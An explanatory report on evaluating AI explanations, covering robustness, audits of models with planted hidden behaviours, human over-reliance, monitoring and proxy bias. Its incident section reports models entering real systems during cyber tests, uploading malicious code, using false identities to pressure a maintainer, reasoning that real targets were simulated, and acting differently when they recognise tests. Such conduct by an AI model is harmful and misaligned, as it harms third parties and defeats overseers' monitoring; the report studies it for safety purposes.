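Two applicants who differ by one euro of income should normally get the same reasons for a decision. Testers can check this by making small changes to the input that should not matter, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and counting how often the main reason changes.

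*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms and translating text into another language and back flipped only 2 to 3 percent of explanations. Deleting words flipped 20 percent for large language models and 83 percent for an older type of text model, but this result is harder to interpret because deleting a word can change a text's meaning, in which case the explanation should change too. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, and it can still make an explanation method less accurate. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a method that identifies which messages led a chatbot to an unsafe answer scored 61.9 out of 100 on F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed messages and false alarms. Its score fell to 46.9 after the researchers paraphrased the user's messages.

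A model may also respond very differently to inputs that look alike to a person. If a lender's model treats incomes below 30,000 euros differently, a one-euro change at that threshold should alter the explanation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes defining similar inputs partly by the model's outputs. With a language model, the tester also has to measure how much the explanation varies when the input stays the same. A method that gives everyone the same reasons would pass this robustness test perfectly, so testers need to run the randomisation test as well.

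### Predicting new outputs

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this simulatability, and Sun calculates it as

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose people predict 70 percent of a model's decisions correctly without explanations and 80 percent with them. The gain is 10 percentage points, which removes a third of their errors. Both descriptions are correct, but the second sounds more impressive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of errors, which corresponds to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points.

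Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that language models' explanations helped both people and other models predict answers to altered questions, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how the questions were altered. An organisation should therefore draw its test cases from the kind of inputs it receives.

Using a language model as the predictor saves money, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that it can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer itself. A written explanation can also reveal the answer. A useful control is to supply an explanation from a different case. If the predictor does just as well, the original explanation contributed nothing. Even a real gain doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. "The model refers claims from this postcode" might predict referrals well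 only because the model uses earlier claims and more people there have made them.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose behaviour has a cause they planted. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, with each model following a small hidden decision tree. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of an interpretability tool, and comparing them with the rest shows whether the tool helped them predict.

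*AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals helped less, and only sometimes. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

A planted cause may not work as intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring the behaviour to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

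A method that finds planted causes may still miss natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant behaviours with narrow extra training, and that nobody knows how well the results transfer. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to explain something harder.

A deployer can run a simple test of an explanation method on a hosted language model. One employee adds an instruction such as "refer any claim for a second-hand item", checks that it changes which claims the model refers, and hides it from the colleagues who investigate the model's behaviour. If the method does not lead them to second-hand items, they should not trust it with a real case.

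### Clinicians and borrowers

An explanation can pass all these tests and still fail to help its reader. The main danger is over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Controlled experiments show that explanations often don't reduce over-reliance, although they should do so by exposing bad reasoning.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased version of the model. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the patient's chest X-ray.

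The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model's two results was not statistically significant (95 percent interval, −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped slightly or not at all.

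The errors should have been easy to see because the explanations pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice. But the study was an online survey, and clinicians might take more care with real patients.

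The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge five credit decisions, and paid them for correct judgements (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). Two decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. In one rejection, the algorithm had used false data about a debt. In another, it relied only on past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

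Each participant saw one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it ignored. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the comparison group's results and the other groups' differences from it, in percentage points.

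| Result | All data | Factors used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The decision rule described the algorithm's logic perfectly faithfully, yet people who saw it were the worst at noticing that the logic was bad. They were also more confident than the comparison group. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

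Every group received some explanation, so the trial cannot show whether giving an explanation is better than giving none. It also used a simple algorithm and imaginary applicants, unlike real lending. Still, the trial was large and randomised, and it is directly relevant to the EU's reason for requiring explanations, which is to let people contest decisions. More than 90 percent of participants in every group said they found the explanation helpful, so asking customers that question would not have revealed the problem.

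### Explanations written by language models

Language models write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with a language model's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. When the answer was right and came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67 to 78 percent. Explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

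Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and mathematics problems that participants could follow but mostly not solve. Each group of 25 people judged four right and four wrong answers per person:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
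| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their results support this only weakly, because the reasoning made people accept correct answers more often but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Showing arguments for and against an answer helped most when the answer was wrong, but with only about 100 judgements behind each percentage, a 7-point improvement could easily be chance.

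They also found that in 83 percent of cases, people considered the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer existed. The figure for the AI's own reasoning was 57 percent.

### Why a plausible explanation can hide an error

When an explanation seems sensible, people may rely on it instead of checking the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an output without verifying it when a task demands too much of them.

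In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which flaws readers notice in a model's explanations. They showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a scene, with reasoning that was either sound or contained one planted error. Readers flagged contradictions 69 percent of the time and invented details 66 percent, but missing steps only 39 percent. They also flagged 16 percent of the sound explanations. Their trust closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict. A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model.

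The weakness with omissions matters because unfaithful explanations often leave something out, as the hint tests on written reasoning showed. Park's readers could at least have noticed a gap in the argument, but when a model gives a complete argument that leaves out a hidden influence, careful reading alone will not reveal the omission.

### When explanations helped

Explanations help most when readers can check them against something else. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy, which was then 48.8 percent, but it made them more confident. A second study, with 100 people, found no significant benefit from any type of explanation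 on these puzzles.

The results were very different for 80 people answering verbal logic questions from a US law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, they got 48.5 percent right. When they also saw a language model's explanation, they got 72.5 percent right, which was better than the AI's own 60 percent. They corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes with the explanation, compared with 27.5 percent without it. One plausible reason for the difference between the studies is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. However, the studies also used different AI models.

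Kim and colleagues found that sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. For example, one wrong explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. In an earlier, smaller study by the same team, people overcame wrong answers from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources.

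How an organisation sets up the task also affects how well people use explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which systems that prompted people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. Over-reliance also fell when people had more to gain from checking. A reviewer with a target of 60 cases an hour has little reason to open a source.

### Human review as a safeguard

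Many organisations rely on an employee, often called a human in the loop, to review each output. Financial regulators have begun to doubt this approach. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important.

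The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar concern from members of its AI forum, who said human review may come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents. In the June minutes, a working group still lists human review among the ways to make generative AI explainable and transparent, along with adversarial testing and auditable records.

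The experiments support the doubts. Even in the best case, the logic questions, where the AI was wrong 40 percent of the time, people left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Reviewers of a more accurate system see errors less often and may look less carefully.

An organisation can test whether explanations help its own reviewers catch errors. It adds outputs that it knows to be wrong to their normal queue, shows the explanation to a random half of the reviewers, and intercepts the planted errors before they affect anyone. It should count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs that they overturn, because an explanation that makes them suspicious of everything would raise the number of errors caught without helping them tell right from wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of errors caught, each group needs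 to judge about 390 planted errors, or more if a few reviewers judge most of them.

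## Using explanations to investigate and monitor safety failures

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic had revised this view by September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated. Anthropic also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The correction affects the remedy, because securing the test network may be enough if a model has made an honest mistake, but a model that explains away inconvenient evidence may do so in other settings too.

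### Finding the incidents

All four incidents occurred in exercises from one outside supplier, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open.

- Fifteen outside machines installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded to a public software repository, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
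- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents with an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident came to light in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater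 severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search, and it might still miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

### What each method contributed

The Mythos 5 run, which worries Anthropic most, lasted 1,881 actions. Investigators examined it in four ways.

The investigators first read the model's written reasoning. It described the results of the model's actions as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time, and in another 27 percent it did not address whether they were real or simulated. It clearly identified a result as evidence of the real internet in only three cases. The investigators then showed each result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the task changed how it interpreted it.

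Next, the investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88 percent of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The model also acknowledged this more often, in 27 percent of answers rather than 13, when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7 percent.

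The third method was to edit the record and rerun the model from that point. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every run, though in 22 percent of runs the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model took three more turns first. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

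Finally, the investigators used natural language autoencoders, which turn the model's activations into written descriptions. The descriptions contained signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can be wrong. Some described the model as building a justification for continuing, but they may only summarise a passage in which the model openly argued that it could continue.

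Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is hard to reconcile with its mistake in July, which came from relying on written reasoning. The edited reruns deserve more weight in deciding what caused an action because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. However, they start from a record that may already contain misbehaviour, and the model may just be continuing it.

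The reruns also showed that similar incidents can have different causes. Opus 4.7 had written openly that the company it attacked was real, so the investigators tested whether permission mattered more:

| Added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
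| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed it was allowed to attack, and with the notice in place it mostly read pages. Only 5.5 percent of reruns from the point where the research model decided to stop ended the same way within ten actions. An investigator who had read only the original transcript would have taken that decision for good judgement and thought the model more cautious than it was.

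### Possible causes in training

Anthropic is most confident about the configuration error, and believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated. It is less sure why the models behaved as they did once connected, and found no single root cause in their training.

Its best evidence concerns training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises of this kind and another without them, and released the second, which employees found more usable. It later compared the released model with a version trained from the same midpoint on a broader set of these exercises. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, averaged about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with more exercises. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving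 the exercises out was a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour.

Two other explanations are more tentative. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, make models more willing to cross boundaries. In one simulated attack scenario, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models did. Models may also learn to treat an environment as fake when they are unsure, because many of their training tasks use mock websites. However, Mythos 5 used that excuse for reckless actions less often as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward the excuse.

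### The AI Security Institute's investigation

AISI had a separate incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access and turned off their cybersecurity filters to measure their maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI then looked for earlier cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts by the time of publication.

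AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considers the case about as serious as the September one, although Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods.

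In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restored the run to the moment before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated everything that followed. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

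Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Even so, a deployer cannot assume that an agent will refrain from an action just because it calls that action unacceptable in an interview.

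Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning, and it closely matches what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They suspect that training favours conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

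### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations built simulated versions of the incidents and found that newer Claude models did much less harm than Mythos 5:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action, such as creating a false identity. Anthropic thinks better training probably explains some of the improvement, but AISI says it cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising when they are being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so far more often.

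Anthropic's own readings of its models' internal activity give some support to AISI's doubt. According to cheema, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and had already done so in 32 percent for Opus 5 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

Such awareness could make a model behave better if it infers that its conduct is being examined, or make it more willing to attack targets if it infers that they are fake. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly written that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of AISI's runs, but in 89 percent it also wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

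Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 is the best evidence that training reduced the attacks, since both versions came from the same point midway through training. But the extra exercises could also have taught the model what such tests look like. A more direct check would be to suppress the internal pattern linked to recognising tests, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and run the newer models through AISI's scenarios again. If they still rarely attacked, training would be the better explanation. Until someone shows that result, a deployer should not assume that the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent would carry over to real use.

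### Remedies with and without an explanation

AISI could make the most urgent fixes without knowing why the models had acted. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most testing. AISI published its explanation of the model's behaviour three weeks later.

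The explanations led to other changes. Anthropic added a test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, because its earlier tests had never combined an impossible task with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. It is also expanding the training that rewards models for stopping. Neither change would have been an obvious response to the July explanation, which attributed the problem to the test set-up.

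Deployers of hosted models can adopt some simpler measures suggested by the reruns. An agent's instructions should state which systems and accounts it may use, and the software should repeat those limits just before risky actions, since earlier reminders stopped working within a few turns. The agent also needs a way to give up. When investigators let the research model quit without a penalty, it abandoned the task in every rerun that started from the point where it lost its original target. Deployers should test these measures on their own agents, because the evidence comes from a few unusual runs.

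### Monitoring live traffic

A monitor checks outputs as the model produces them, or soon afterwards. One kind is a separate language model that reads the text. Another is a probe, which is much cheaper because the server has already calculated the activations it reads. A typical system works like this:

1. As the model reads a request and writes its answer, a probe scores the activations at each token.
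2. The software combines the scores, for example by averaging them over a stretch of text.
3. If the result exceeds a threshold, a slower and more accurate classifier reads the whole exchange.
4. If that classifier agrees, the software blocks the answer, pauses the agent or sends the case to a person.

Customers of a hosted model cannot use a probe, but they can still run a text classifier on the inputs and outputs they see.

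Two papers from early 2026 describe probes in commercial services. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic combined probes with text classifiers to stop people from extracting dangerous information. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as one large classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probe designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, a serious problem for monitoring agents. They developed probes that handled long inputs better, and found that pairing probes with a language model was accurate and used little compute. Google used these findings in the probes it runs on Gemini.

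### Why most alarms are false

When harmful outputs are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

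90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9 percent

At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all. Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 percent, so better detection hardly helps. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent.

Anthropic's published refusal rate of 0.05 percent is 5 in every 10,000 exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every harmful one, four of every five refusals would affect harmless exchanges. That may be acceptable when the harm is severe and a refusal only slightly inconveniences the user.

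A second check on the flagged cases can remove most of the false alarms. The table assumes that it keeps 90 percent of the real ones:

| Checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check clears 80% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |

In the last row, a person would need only about 15 hours to review the remaining alarms. The second check runs on only about 1 percent of outputs, so it is practical to use one that is slow and expensive. But it discards 9 real alarms, so the whole system now misses 19 of the 100 harmful outputs.

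The second check will clear fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. If both tend to flag any mention of hacking, the second check will confirm many of the monitor's errors. It works better when it uses different evidence, such as the record of what the agent did.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show why this matters. It ran them on the records of three of the incidents to see how much they would have caught:

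| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Classifier that approves a coding agent's actions | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reads everything | About 1% of actions | Would have flagged the incident | About 50% of actions |
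| Offline monitor without the written reasoning | About 50% of actions | Nothing | No figure |

The cybersecurity classifiers appear to perform best, but they flag all hacking, including legitimate exercises, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. The offline monitor is a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong, much as a plausible explanation can mislead a person. With the research model, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. An organisation that has the reasoning should therefore run the monitor both with and without it, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

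These tests used known incidents, so they do not measure how many false alarms the monitors would raise in ordinary use. False alarms accumulate over long runs. At a rate of 1 percent per action, a harmless run as long as Mythos 5's would produce about 19. An agent monitor therefore needs a threshold for the whole run as well as for each action.

### Recording the findings in a risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of its known risks and what it is doing about them. An entry based on an explanation should also record how good the explanation is. Take the invented agent that paid an invoice to the wrong account after reading an email with new bank details:

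| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent accepts new bank details from an email |
| Evidence | Wrong payment in 31 of 50 reruns after it opened the email, 2 of 50 before it did, and 1 of 50 with the old details restored |
| Confidence | High for this invoice; low for other suppliers and other wording |
| Remedy | The payment software holds any transfer to a new account until an employee has phoned the supplier |
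| Test | 200 reruns with varied emails and the hold in place, repeated after each model update |

The test should count attempted payments as well as completed ones. If the hold works, no money goes to the wrong account, but the agent may still try to send it in 60 percent of runs. The organisation has then contained the failure without correcting the agent's behaviour, and the entry should stay open in case someone later connects the agent to a payment system without a hold.

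An incident with several causes needs an entry for each, because the confidence and the remedy can differ. For the Mythos 5 incident, the open network connection would be a near-certain cause, and a simple test would be to try to reach the internet from inside the environment. The missing training exercises would be a probable cause, and the test would use scenarios that the model has not met in training and does not recognise as a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a useful pattern for the confidence field. It divides its case into separate claims, qualifies many of them with wording such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

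A clean test result should also be reported with the highest failure rate it leaves plausible. If 200 reruns produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, an agent that pays 1,000 such invoices a year would make about 15 wrong payments, so the organisation may need more reruns before it can accept the remaining risk.

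## Using explanations to find and reduce bias

An explanation of one output doesn't show whether a model is biased, because bias is a pattern across cases. For example, a lender may correctly tell a woman that it refused her a loan because she works part-time, but finding out whether its model is unfair to women requires comparing outcomes for many women and men.

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral process produces worse outcomes for one group. Lenders measure it with the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. Disparate treatment means that a decision used a protected trait, such as race or sex, or a proxy for it. Sharma, who works at the US lender Upstart, observes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) that methods for measuring disparate impact are well established, but researchers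 have done less on detecting disparate treatment. Explanations are mainly useful for disparate treatment, because it concerns what information the model used.

### Why zero attribution does not rule out discrimination

Suppose a lender trains a model to imitate its loan officers, who in the past refused 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men, whatever hours they worked. The lender deletes sex from the data and leaves part-time work as the only input. All the figures are invented:

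| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Work part-time | 600 | 200 |
| Refused by the officers | 300 | 100 |
| Refused by the model | 600 | 200 |

The officers refused 25 percent of part-time workers (180 women and 20 men out of 800) and about 17 percent of full-time workers (120 women and 80 men out of 1,200). The model learns these two rates as its scores. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above the overall average of 20 percent, it refuses every part-time worker.

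Sex has an attribution of zero for every applicant, and changing "Ms" to "Mr" on an application does not change the model's output. Yet the model approves 40 percent of women and 80 percent of men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.5. This gap of 40 percentage points is twice the officers' gap. Part-time work is a proxy for sex, since it predicts the officers' refusals only because more women work part-time.

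*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats a negligible SHAP value for a protected trait as equivalent to demographic parity, which means that the model's scores do not depend on the trait, but the example shows that the two are not equivalent. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) found something similar in the Adult dataset, a widely used set of US income records. Sex was among the least important inputs by SHAP value, while marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex, were among the most important.

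If a model uses part-time work as a proxy for sex, a part-time man would get the same explanation as a part-time woman, so neither explanation reveals the proxy. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that, under its formal definition of a proxy, nobody can identify one in a decision without background knowledge that links an input to the protected trait.

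### Looking for proxies

An analyst can get that knowledge by fitting two regressions to the same outcomes, one with the protected trait and one without it. In the example, part-time work appears to raise the chance of refusal by 8.3 points. Once the analyst adds sex, the effect of part-time work falls to zero and the effect of sex is 20 points. With real data, the effect usually shrinks without reaching zero, which suggests the input also carries information of its own. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes this test for insurance and notes that the US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race.

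Another way to find bias is to test how well the inputs predict the protected trait, then use attributions to check whether the model relies on the inputs that predict it best. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari did this with 30,000 Taiwanese credit records in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026). They trained models to predict gender from the other inputs. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65, meaning that it ranked a random pair of one woman and one man correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The credit limit and the latest bill helped predict gender and were also among the most influential financial inputs for predicting default.

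Navya and colleagues show that the credit models could have used gender indirectly, which is a reason to monitor them, but not that women got worse decisions as a result. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the models contain hidden discrimination. The same models came close to the ideal on standard measures of group fairness, with adverse impact ratios of up to 0.99.

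Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value of an input, since an average can hide a small group that the input identifies almost perfectly. A fixed cut-off, such as flagging any value for which 95 percent of people belong to one group, would be unfair to rare groups. If the group makes up half of all applicants, a value has to be 19 times as common among its members as among others to reach that cut-off. If the group makes up 3 percent, the value has to be about 614 times as common. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, B, and calculates the cut-off for each group from its share of applicants, π:

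T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the cut-off is 95 percent for the larger group and 37 percent for the smaller one. The lender chooses B, and with a high value the test can miss harmful proxies. In the invented example, part-time work is only three times as common among women, so it would pass easily even though it caused the whole disparity. The test measures what an input reveals, so the lender still has to check how the model uses it. US lenders rarely record race and usually estimate it, often from surnames and addresses, which adds error to all of these tests.

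### Testing with matched applications

A language model that reads CVs has no fixed list of inputs to check, so researchers usually test it with pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another demographic cue. Comparing the model's outputs for one applicant can show whether the cue affected that decision, and repeating the test over many applicants measures how much the cue changes outcomes for a group.

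Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. It chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

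(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. An employer could detect a gap like this with far fewer than 24,000 pairs. With the same share of split decisions, about 1,000 pairs would give it an 80 percent chance of doing so.

### The 2025 hiring study

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions against bias still work when the task looks more like real recruitment. They used real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The hosted models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open-weight models were Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal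 reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

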